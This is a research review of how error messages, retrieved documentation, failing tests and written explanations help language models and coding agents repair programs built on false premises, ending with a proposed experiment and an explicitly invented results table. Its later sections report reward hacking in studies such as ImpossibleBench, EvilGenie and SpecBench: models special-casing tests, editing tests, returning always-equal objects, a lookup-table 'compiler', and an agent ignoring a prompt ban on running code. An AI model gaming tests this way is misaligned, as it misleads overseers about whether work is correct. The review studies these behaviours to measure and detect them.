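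A third example contains neither kind of help. A coding assistant had to compute a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, using PyTorch's built-in version if the installed release had one. The assistant searched the web, couldn't confirm that the release included the function, and wrote its own approximation, which was too inaccurate for large inputs. The test reported only that two sets of numbers were not close, which wouldn't lead a model to the built-in function.

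The published gains combine all these kinds of message, but the small models' results suggest that many messages supplied the missing fact or narrowed the choices enough for a small model to find it. GPT-4.1 nano began almost 15 points behind GPT-4.1 and finished 4 points ahead. If the corrections had come mainly from the models' stored knowledge, the larger model should have kept an advantage.

Some corrections don't require a different function, as the repaired `expm` program shows. The most common change in the benchmark was also to a function's arguments or attributes, which leaves the function's name the same. So although the share of programs using the reference functions barely changed, models didn't necessarily work around the function they had misunderstood.

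Some repaired programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. GPT-4.1's first programs passed the visible and hidden tests at almost the same rate, but after feedback it passed 76.8% of the visible tests and 63.4% of the hidden ones. This gap could come from special-casing the visible tests or from a revised premise that is still only partly right. The comparison with first programs also doesn't show how much a second attempt without feedback would have improved the results.

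In a separate experiment, the models received three retrieved pages of documentation and had one attempt at each problem. GPT-4.1 solved 58.5% of the problems this way, compared with 63.4% after an error message. The comparison slightly favours the error message, because it came with a second attempt and because the search found only about half of the relevant documents. Still, Misra and colleagues provide good evidence that a specific error message can be as useful as documentation.

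### Raw errors or retrieved knowledge

A fairer test gives the model the same failed program with either the error alone or the error plus relevant facts. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with ROOT, a large C++ framework for analysing particle physics data. The test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is much newer than most models in the other library experiments.

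The experiment took 113 tasks on which the model's first program had failed and continued each one under two conditions. Both started with the same code, error output and background material, and both allowed up to five repairs. In the first condition, the model received the raw output of each failed run. In the second, another model read the error and could look up at most three relevant items, such as a class definition, in a map of ROOT's source code. The full text of those items then went into the repair prompt.

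| | Raw errors | Errors with optional retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired after one round | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Repaired within five rounds | 67 of 113 (59.3%) | 88 of 113 (77.9%) |
| Judged correct against a reference solution | 44 of 85 | 56 of 85 |

The model repaired 26 programs with retrieval but not with raw errors, and 5 with raw errors but not with retrieval. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.0002). The gap widened from 8 points after one round to 19 after five, as we would expect if some programs needed a fact that further error messages didn't reveal.

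The comparison nearly isolates the benefit of supplying facts. However, the raw-error condition removed both access to the source code and the second model that read each error and planned the next step, and that planning may have helped by itself. Both conditions kept the documentation and examples retrieved for the first program, so the model still had some relevant knowledge in the raw-error condition. Sun and colleagues also didn't sort the failures into premise faults and structural ones.

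The model still repaired 59% of the programs when given raw errors. ROOT is public and widely used, and the model may have learned much of it in training. Sun and colleagues expect retrieval to help at least as much for software that never appeared in training. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that supplying a premise matters most when the model can't recall it.

### What documentation leaves out

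Documentation may not contain the fact the model needs. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on tasks that stand in for work with a company's private library. On one benchmark, based on the little-known library ndonnx, the prompt included the documentation for every required function. With this documentation, the strongest model, GLM-4-Plus, went from solving 34.9% of the tasks to 56.2%, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, from 12.2% to 44.8%. All three models still failed on more than 40% of the tasks.

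In one failed program, the model called `len(x)` to get the length of an ndonnx array. This works for most Python sequences but not for that type of array. The documentation in the prompt described the functions the task required but didn't contradict the model's assumption about `len`. Running the program produced an error message saying that an object of this type has no length. An error message can therefore expose a false premise that the documentation for the functions a task requires doesn't address.

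Li, Chen and colleagues built a system that turns such failures into written advice for the model to use on later tasks. Adding it to several methods that retrieve documentation raised success by an average of 18.4 percentage points. This suggests that documentation and error messages work best together, since the documentation describes what exists and the errors show which of the model's other assumptions are wrong.

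### False premises in the request

A false premise can also come from the user. Two benchmarks test whether models object to requests that contain one, but neither gives the model feedback on its answer and asks for a repair. They therefore measure whether a model notices a false premise, which is only the first step towards correcting it.

Dasu and colleagues, who proposed the perfect-debugger test, wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some require the impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name packages or features that don't exist. Across 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, 54% of responses contained ungrounded code, meaning code that relies on something invented or includes a claim that can't be true. Another 31% were refusals, and most of the rest gave a sound answer in another way, such as by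 correcting a misspelled package name.

The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses on 91 similar tasks that did have a solution, so they weren't refusing at random. Larger models recognised more of the impossible requests, but the improvement was much smaller for packages and features that don't exist. The table gives the share of responses with ungrounded code.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
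|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The same pattern appears within one model family. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B had the same overall rate of ungrounded code, 46%. The larger model did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no better on nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%).

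This is probably because textbooks explain well-known impossibility results, while hardly anyone writes down which packages don't exist. An unfamiliar name might also belong to a package released after training. The invented package `dotenv-vault-lite` has a plausible name, and it fooled 16 of the 17 models. The models did much better with misspelled names of real packages, where only 14% of responses were ungrounded, because they could compare the misspelling with a name they knew. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the official registries, since even larger models still don't know which packages exist.

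In about 19% of the ungrounded responses, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. This figure is rough because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. All the models were open, so the overall rates may not apply to the leading commercial models.

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested whether models can detect a faulty premise when asked to look for one. Its benchmark, FPBench, has 1,800 altered programming problems. Some lack a necessary detail, such as a constant or an operator, and others contain a misleading comment or hint. The 15 models attempted each problem with and without an instruction to check its premises first.

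| Model | Faulty premises reported, without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 46% |
| Average of all 15 models | 28% | 65% |

The instruction more than doubled the average detection rate without revealing anything about the fault, so the models could often find faults they otherwise ignored. The figures cover only faulty problems, so they don't show how often the instruction would make a model object to a sound one. Many of the alterations also remove information instead of adding a false claim, and filling in an obvious gap without comment can be reasonable.

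A failing test in a repair loop can prompt the same kind of check, but only if the false premise makes the program fail. Dasu and colleagues estimate that 47% of their ungrounded responses would fail because they use a package, module or function that doesn't exist. Another 43% could compile and run, with the false claim appearing only in a name, a comment or the explanation. A loop that responds only to crashes would leave those programs unchanged.

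## Records of coding agents at work

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one short program and a message about its failure. A coding agent is a language model that can also search a project's files, edit them and run commands, often for dozens of steps. It chooses when to test its work and when to stop. Logs of these runs cover long tasks, real projects and the agent's own decisions about testing, which experiments on single functions leave out.

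Logs alone are weak evidence about causes. If an agent fails more often on tasks where it ran more tests, the testing may have distracted it, or it may have tested more because those tasks were harder. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to set the conditions themselves or find something in the logs that was decided at random.

### Agents that check their own patches

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 7,745 public logs of agents fixing real bugs from SWE-bench. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, but some combinations of agent and model averaged 2 runs and others almost 19. Tests passed more often late in a task than early on. This doesn't prove that testing improved the patches, because a test for a bug will fail until the bug is fixed, whether or not testing led to the fix.

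The researchers therefore had three agents attempt the same 200 bugs with and without permission to run the project's code. The table covers the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the agent changed code after running it | 67.5% | 31.0% |
| Bugs fixed when the agent could run code | 65.5% | 74.0% |
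| Bugs fixed when it could not | 63.5% | 73.5% |
| Persistent failures in which the agent's own tests had passed | 81% | 100% |

Together, the two agents changed code after running it in 49.2% of tasks. Permission to run code raised the share of bugs fixed by an average of only 1.25 percentage points. Of the 400 pairs of attempts, 21 succeeded only with permission and 16 only without it.

The ban was mostly an instruction in the prompt, and Claude Code sometimes ignored it. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands outright for 100 of the bugs, Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run anything. Running tests may therefore still help by a few percentage points.

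Running code added little partly because the agents seldom needed it to find the fault. On the bugs they fixed both with and without running code, they edited a correct file over 95% of the time even when they couldn't run anything. After an edit, the agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether the fix was correct. On the bugs they failed to fix both with and without running code, those tests had usually passed at least once before the official tests failed. The paper's tables disagree about the number of these failures, so the percentages are approximate. Tests that an agent writes itself can share a false premise with the code they check. The agents never saw the official tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they would have used a failure from a test they didn't write.

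### A random draw in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents by having them revise agent code, including their own. It picks an existing agent and usually draws one of the tasks that agent failed. OpenAI's o1 reads the log of that failure, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes an improvement. A coding agent implements the proposal, and the system tests the revised agent on a sample of tasks.

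*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the system's public logs to test whether a revision was more likely to repair the failure that prompted it than the parent's other failures. The system drew that failure at random, so it differed from the others only by chance, and any systematic advantage must come from showing it. If the draw had not been random, the system might have picked failures that were unusually easy or hard to repair.

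Suppose the parent failed 20 of the tasks on which the revised agent is tested, and the revised agent solves 2 of them. If the feedback made no difference, the failure shown could equally well be any of the 20, so it has a 10% chance of being one of the 2. For revision m, let F_m be the number of the parent's failures on which the revised agent is tested, and R_m the number it repairs. The number of shown failures repaired by chance is then

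expected repairs = Σ R_m / F_m

The sum over the 145 eligible revisions, those that produced a working agent that was then tested on the failure shown, is 16.4, but only 12 revisions repaired that failure. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failure shown and 11.6% for the parent's other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). Because later revisions build on earlier ones, the main test uses an e-value, a measure of evidence that allows for this dependence. The e-value was 0.15, below the 20 needed to reject chance at the 5% level.

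The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. By He's estimate, the data had a 96% chance of revealing a 10-point advantage, but only a 72% chance of revealing a 6-point one.

It also does not show that the feedback was useless. The system encouraged general revisions, and a revision that makes every failure equally likely to be repaired gives no advantage to the one o1 was shown. The system told o1 not to tailor its proposal to the failed task, and the agent that implemented the proposal never saw the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A diagnosis could also have been right even if the edit was insufficient. The models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and revising an agent is a less direct use of feedback than revising the failed program.

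Even so, the best agent in the main run reached 50% on SWE-bench. A typical revision in that run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. When He simulated the run with revisions that had no effect on average, keeping good agents and building on them was enough to reach a median best score of 51%. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned from the failures it was shown.

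### Diagnoses that don't lead to repairs

In follow-up experiments, the model that revised the instructions did see the failure. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions. It then saw one of its failures, drawn at random, along with the correct answer, wrote a diagnosis and revised the instructions. The new instructions fixed that failure in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But on average they fixed about 10 answers and broke about 44, which lowered accuracy by 19 points. More than half of the broken answers were too long or in the wrong format, often after a revision had rewritten the line that controlled both.

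Another version of the instructions contained planted false rules. One required counts to be written as words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". Of the 12 diagnoses written after such failures, 7 mentioned the rule, but 6 of those attributed the failure to the model not following the rule, although the model had followed it. None of the 12 revisions undid the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly.

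Another planted rule told the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Of 6 diagnoses, 5 identified that the model had rounded when it shouldn't have, and all five resulting revisions limited the rule and repaired the failure. The samples are tiny, but they illustrate that a diagnosis can name a cause without the revision repairing anything, a point He makes explicitly. Diagnoses that mentioned the counting rule but treated it as correct did not lead to repairs. The prompt had asked the model to keep the rules on answer format, which might explain why it kept this one, but removing that request only raised the number of successful revisions from 0 to 1 out of 11.

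A second set of experiments, with an analysis plan written in advance, kept the target failure the same and varied the feedback. Qwen3 4B repaired the target failure 20 percentage points more often when the feedback showed that failure than when it showed another from the same category (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

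The clearest repairs came from an agent that wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's orders. Its programs called a library of helper functions with planted bugs. One helper read only the first page of a customer's orders, and another used the subtotal instead of the amount paid. In the most successful condition, the model could edit only the faulty helper and saw an example of a failure the bug had caused. Its revisions repaired 90% of the failures the bug caused on a separate set of questions. When the example came from a different family of questions, they repaired only 26%, even though the model could still edit only the faulty helper.

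Another failure from the same family worked about as well as an example as the target itself, presumably because it had the same cause. The model also saw the library's code, the documentation and the correct answer, so it had good material for working out the right premise. But He used knowledge of the bug to choose where the model could edit, and a real agent would have to find the place itself. When the model was free to rewrite everything, 186 of 357 working revisions left the agent exactly as it was.

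### Correcting a false claim in a real project

Many agents write out their reasoning, so researchers can search it for the premises behind a patch. For *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 400 runs by four open models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. They extracted every claim that could be checked against the task, the original code or a library's documentation. A run contained 191 such claims on average, and at least 9.6% of them were false.

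False claims were nearly as common in successful runs, 96.7% of which contained at least one. Agents often discovered the mistake later or wrote a patch that didn't depend on it. But when people traced the defects in 188 failed patches, they linked 127 of the patches to a false claim. In one case, an agent had to stop ordinary users from creating reserved tags on a forum. It considered whether tags were case-sensitive and concluded "Probably exact". The forum's code converts tags to lower case, so a user could still create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

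Wang and colleagues then replayed each failed run until the agent was about to submit its patch. They sent it a message that corrected one false claim and let it revise the patch. The feedback therefore addressed a premise that the agent had actually stated, on a task of realistic size.

| Model | Claims corrected | Linked defect fixed | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 47 (77%) | 8 |
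| Qwen3.6 27B | 47 | 41 (87%) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34 | 34 (100%) | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40 | 40 (100%) | 3 |
| All | 182 | 162 (89.0%) | 21 (11.5%) |

The two newer models acted on every correction, but the older ones sometimes left the faulty code alone, or changed it and got it wrong again. Qwen3.6 was told that an object's `dict()` method was the right one to call, but it wrote `dict(obj)`, which does something else.

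The gap between 89.0% and 11.5% is a reason not to judge premise repair by whether the whole task passes. Many patches had other defects, and the tests sometimes didn't cover the behaviour the agent had just fixed, as with the reserved tags. Correcting all the linked claims at once still solved only 22 of the 188 failed tasks.

The replays had no control group, so some defects might have disappeared even if the agent had only been asked to check its patch. No message called a claim false without also correcting it, so the experiment can't show whether the agent needed the correction or only needed to know that the claim was false. The people who wrote the corrections already knew how to fix each patch. An automatic checker would have a harder job, because only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs was directly linked to a defect.

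Agents can solve more tasks when they are given a diagnosis of the whole failure. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), five agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 48.5% of their tasks without an added diagnosis and 70.9% with one, though some of the gain may come from information in the tests. The researchers also inspected 48 runs that failed despite a diagnosis. In 28 of them, the diagnosis named a file that the developers' own fix changed, so pointing to the right file was evidently not enough.

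### What a bare rejection does for newer agents

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on recent commercial models. It tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on sequences of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent started each request in a new conversation, with the code as the previous request had left it. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent didn't learn the outcome.

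The models completed 66% to 84% of individual requests, but only 39% to 67% of the sequences ended with every hidden test passing. Agents submitted work because their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed error. When they missed an error, the next request started from faulty code. To separate the effect of that code from the difficulty of the request, the researchers also gave agents the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. The agents then failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

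A second model was little help as a reviewer. Models were right only 53% of the time when asked whether a finished implementation was correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Telling the agents that verification had failed helped much more. Without any message, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. With the message and one chance to repair the code, it repaired 60%. For GPT-6 Astra, the share rose from 12% to 39%. Restarting from the same code without the message didn't help, so the extra attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. The size of the effect on whole requests is less clear, because the paper gives the share of missed requests that the message led agents to fix as a tenth to a third in one place and a third to a half in another.

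More specific feedback worked faster. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed about 30% of their missed requests after one bare rejection and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three bare rejections. A failing test's name identifies the behaviour to reconsider, though it doesn't explain a premise. More than 40% of the misses remained unfixed after eight rejections, so these agents often couldn't find or correct the error when told only that their work was wrong.

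### Repairs that break working code

A repair can fix the reported failure and break something else. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a bug in Django, a web framework, where a routine crashed if its maximum number of passes was zero. The routine set a flag only inside its loop, so the flag had no value if the loop never ran. One patch moved a single line and passed the test for the bug but made 30 other tests fail. The routine needed to set the flag before the loop and reset it on every pass.

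Such regressions are common even with recent agents. In the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, 23% to 43% of the sequences included a request that broke a previously passing test. Allowing a repair after each rejection raised that rate by 3 to 9 percentage points, although more sequences ended successfully. *TensorBench* (2026) found that Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3 but broke existing tests with 36.7% of its patches, up from 28.1%. The rate fell to 23.6% with Codex 5.5.

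The form of the feedback may also affect whether a repair breaks other code. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) checked successful second attempts at real Python bugs against each project's full test suite. Other tests broke in 3 of 54 plain retries and 3 of 67 where the agent had only a written lesson from the failure, compared with 11 of 71 where it had seen the log of its first attempt and 16 of 72 where it had also seen a digest of the failing tests. Seeing the failed tests may encourage patches aimed narrowly at them. However, this was a later analysis of successful attempts only, and many of the broken tests checked code formatting or timing.

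In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) measured how often a model breaks a correct program when it keeps revising. They had Qwen2.5 7B revise programs for 30 short tasks three times, even when the programs were already correct. With up-to-date test reports, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second. The share that had been correct at some point kept rising, to 85.3% by the end, so scoring only the best version would have hidden the loss.

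Feedback that describes an earlier version of the program is a further problem. Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model correct programs, each with a test report from either that program or an earlier, wrong version. They presented every report as describing the current code.

| Report given with a correct program | Programs broken, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Current test report | 4 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 17 |
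| Outdated test report | 34 |

The outdated report did 22.2 points more damage than the current one (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0). Some of the damage may come from being given a long text with nothing useful in it, since the neutral text also broke 17 programs. The neutral text and the outdated report did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

In one task, a program had to encode text by shifting each letter four places through the alphabet. An early version had shifted letters by 12. When the 7-billion-parameter model was shown the report from that version, it changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were accurate, but the claim that the current program had failed on them was false. An explanation in words can go out of date in the same way. For example, "The function assumes that every fourth year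 is a leap year" is useful feedback until the function is repaired, when it becomes false.

Gao and colleagues propose attaching a fingerprint of the code to each test result, discarding results that don't match the current version, and keeping the last version that passed. In a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model, a loop with these safeguards and an extra set of tests broke none of 135 correct programs, while an ordinary loop broke 13. The safeguarded loop also repaired slightly fewer wrong programs, 93 of 135 instead of 100. All 13 broken programs came from three tasks, so the benefit could be due to chance. A test on 24 bugs in real projects was inconclusive because the agents completed so few of them under either kind of loop.

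## How to measure whether the premise was corrected

Most of the experiments so far count a repair as successful when the new program passes its tests. When the fault is a false premise, the program can pass even if the model hasn't corrected it. The model may have special-cased the shown input and left the false rule in place for every other input, or the output may be right for an unrelated reason, as in SemOPT's investment problem. A program with the right premise can also fail because the expected output is wrong.

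### Tests that contradict the task

Researchers can give a model a deliberately wrong test to see whether it will violate the task description to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that no program could both follow the task description and pass. In one task, a function counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects 3.

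The benchmark has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks, each in two versions. The one-off version changes the expected output of one test, and the conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the model to stop and explain if a test contradicts the description, and not to edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues therefore count any pass as cheating.

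GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models special-cased, some edited the tests, and others wrote objects that compared equal to any value or functions that returned a different value on the second call. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

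Repeated feedback, which every repair loop relies on, made cheating somewhat more common. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The prompt had a much larger effect. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest.

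Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240. But in *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that on ImpossibleBench's own LiveCodeBench tasks, Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120, always by special-casing.

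Unclear instructions probably caused some of the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment. They told the models to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added that the description takes priority over a contradictory test, the models, including those that had cheated most, did not cheat in any of the 280 attempts.

None of these rates shows how often models special-case a correct test. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, but it can pass a correct test by correcting its premise.

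### Wrong tests in an ordinary benchmark

Wrong tests also occur by accident. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, examined 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and found nine whose tests contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several valid answers. They gave all 154 to the coding agents Codex (with GPT-5), Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4) and Gemini CLI (with Gemini 2.5 Pro).

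| | Sound problems (145) | Problems with faulty tests (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex hard-coded test cases | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code hard-coded test cases | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI hard-coded test cases | 0 | 2 |

The agents hard-coded test cases in about 1% of attempts on problems with correct tests and 33% of attempts on problems with faulty tests. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large. It suggests that hard-coding is fairly rare when the tests are correct, at least for these agents, and that a few faulty tests can account for much of the hard-coding.

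A wrong test can also make a model replace a true premise with a false one, and the loop then records the change as a repair. In one of Ozer and Nti's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped a rule required by the description because the program could pass the contradictory test only by ignoring that rule. Tests can also become wrong over time. A test written for one version of a library may reject a program that is correct for the next version.

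Running a reference solution catches some of these problems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, provides a program for each task that passes all its tests. That program proves that the tests don't contradict each other, but it could share a false premise with them. For an experiment on premises, someone should also work out the expected outputs from the task description or documentation without looking at the reference program.

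### Held-out tests of the same premise

Even correct held-out tests can show whether the premise was corrected only if their results depend on that premise. Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A random sample can easily miss the few inputs on which a true rule and a false one give different answers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues more generally that a passing score supports a claim about ability only if the tests reject wrong programs.

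One way to choose such tests is to list the wrong programs a model might write and find an input that exposes each one. For example, the election program in the experiment by Olausson and colleagues wrongly required the winner to have more than half of all votes instead of more votes than anyone else. The table compares three wrong programs on invented vote counts, assuming that a tie for first place leads to a runoff.

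| Votes | Correct result | Still requires more than half | Special-cases the shown test | Always picks a candidate with the most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3, 1 (shown) | First candidate wins | wrong | right | right |
| 5, 4, 3 (held-out) | First candidate wins | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4, 4, 3 (held-out) | Runoff | right | right | wrong |
| 7, 2, 2 (held-out) | First candidate wins | right | right | right |

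The election with 5, 4 and 3 votes depends on the same premise as the shown test but uses a different input, so it exposes a special case written only for the shown test. The tie tests for over-correction, in which a model abandons its old rule even where that rule gave the right answer. For the leap-year function, 2100 exposes the special case and 2000 tests for over-correction. Every program gets the landslide right, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The winner's position should also vary, or a program that always returns the first candidate will pass every test that has a winner.

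A good test for over-correction changes the failing input as little as possible. For example, if the vote counts are 5, 4 and 3, taking one vote from the leader creates a tie. Dasu and colleagues similarly used 91 solvable requests that differ from impossible ones by a minimal edit, such as replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused every unfamiliar request would do badly on these 91.

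### What a held-out failure means

The most extreme example of special-casing in *SpecBench* is a C "compiler" that Codex produced. It looked up each shown test program in a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs instead of translating it. It passed 97% of the shown tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the shown tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the shown tests.

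Most of the gaps Zhao and colleagues found were unintentional. In one database program, each type of query worked separately but combinations often failed, so the program passed all the shown tests and only 35% of the held-out ones.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that learn to exploit tests, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones does not prove cheating. In the *EvilGenie* results on sound problems, nine programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, three used a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem, and only two involved hard-coding. Three other programs used a similar rule of thumb and passed all the held-out tests.

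*Countdown-Code* also recommends calculating the cheating rate only among programs that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that fails everything would have a cheating rate of zero. The same denominator suits special-casing in repair, but each type of feedback produces a different set of passing programs, which makes the rates harder to compare. Researchers should therefore also report how many of the originally failing programs end up passing both the visible and the held-out tests.

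### Shuffled explanations

Held-out tests can show that a premise changed, but not that the explanation in the feedback caused the change. The model might have found the right premise by chance or from the test results alone. One control is to give the model an explanation written for a different program.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used this control with CodeGen-Mono, a now-obsolete 6.1-billion-parameter model. They took MBPP tasks on which the model had produced no correct program in 30 tries, and paid people to explain what was wrong with one program per task and how to fix it. Then they shuffled the explanations among the programs.

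| Explanation | One repair passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this program | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Written for another program | 0.4% | 4.0% |

The model evidently used the content of the explanations. Most of them probably included both the fault and the correction, because the instructions required both. In one explanation, the fault was that a function added the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive numbers, and the correction was to ignore negatives and zero.

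The wrong explanations may have done harm, so the difference of 9.8 points doesn't measure how much the right ones helped. Measuring that benefit requires another condition with no explanation, and a placebo like İşcan's would show the effect of the extra text. The improvement in Aphale and Singh's robot-arm experiment would have looked like the result of a correct diagnosis if the experiment hadn't included mismatched instructions. Chen and colleagues also found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, often wrote a correct repair even when its own explanation was wrong.

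### Reading the new program's rule

The most direct check is to read the new program and write down the rule it follows. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of special-casing, such as branches that depend on a sample input, an expected string or the name of a test file. Some special-casing is harder to recognise. In a patch to Carbon, a PHP library for dates, the visible tests used the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, so an agent wrote a branch that depended on whether someone had changed those factors. The branch looks like a general rule, and only a reader who knows how the library should behave can tell whether it is one.

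Reading the code also identifies programs that have the right premise but fail because of a small coding mistake. A pass rate counts these programs as failed repairs.

Language models can do some of this reading. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the sound problems and, as far as they could tell, missed no cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models acting as judges detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent made a program prefer an outdated database setting, the opposite of what the task required, and the judge accepted "backward compatibility" as the reason. Changes across several files are harder to judge than a single short program, and an agent's account of its changes can mislead the judge.

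For premise repair, the judge should receive the right premise and the new code, but not the agent's explanation or any indication of which kind of feedback the agent received. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had particular trouble judging corrections that Gemini 3 Flash could make only with help.

### An experiment that crosses fault and feedback

These controls fit into one experiment, which could run as follows:

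1. Collect failed programs that the model wrote itself, so that any false premises are its own.
2. Have two people label each fault as structural or premise, using the perfect-debugger test, and exclude programs with both. Keep 100 of each.
3. Write held-out tests for each program, including tests for over-correction, before any repair begins.
4. In a separate conversation, ask the model a question that reveals whether it knows the right premise.
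5. Give the model each failed program's task under six conditions, and let it write one new program in each.
6. Run all the tests, and have readers who don't know the condition write down each new program's rule.

| Condition | What the model receives besides the task |
|---|---|
| Resampling | Nothing |
| Verdict | The failed program and a statement that it is wrong |
| Failing tests | The failed program, with the input, expected output and actual output of a failed test |
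| Shuffled explanation | The same as for failing tests, plus a naming explanation written for another program |
| Naming | The same as for failing tests, plus an explanation that says what is wrong |
| Supplying | The same as for naming, plus the correction |

For a structural fault, the naming explanation identifies the faulty expression, and the supplying explanation also gives the correct one. The shuffled explanation should come from a program with the same kind of fault and be about as long as the original explanation. The model can write one new program in each condition, but explanations may lead it to write more text, so researchers should also report how much text it generates.

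The counts in the next table are invented. The repair rate is the share of the 100 programs whose replacement passes the shown tests, and the gain is that rate minus the rate for resampling, in percentage points.

| Fault | Feedback | Repair rate | Gain over resampling | Passing programs that fail held-out tests | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Resampling | 50% | – | 2 of 50 (4%) | 48 |
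| Structural | Verdict | 45% | −5 | 2 of 45 (4%) | 43 |
| Structural | Failing tests | 70% | +20 | 7 of 70 (10%) | 63 |
| Structural | Shuffled explanation | 65% | +15 | 7 of 65 (11%) | 58 |
| Structural | Naming | 80% | +30 | 4 of 80 (5%) | 76 |
| Structural | Supplying | 90% | +40 | 3 of 90 (3%) | 87 |
| Premise | Resampling | 20% | – | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 |
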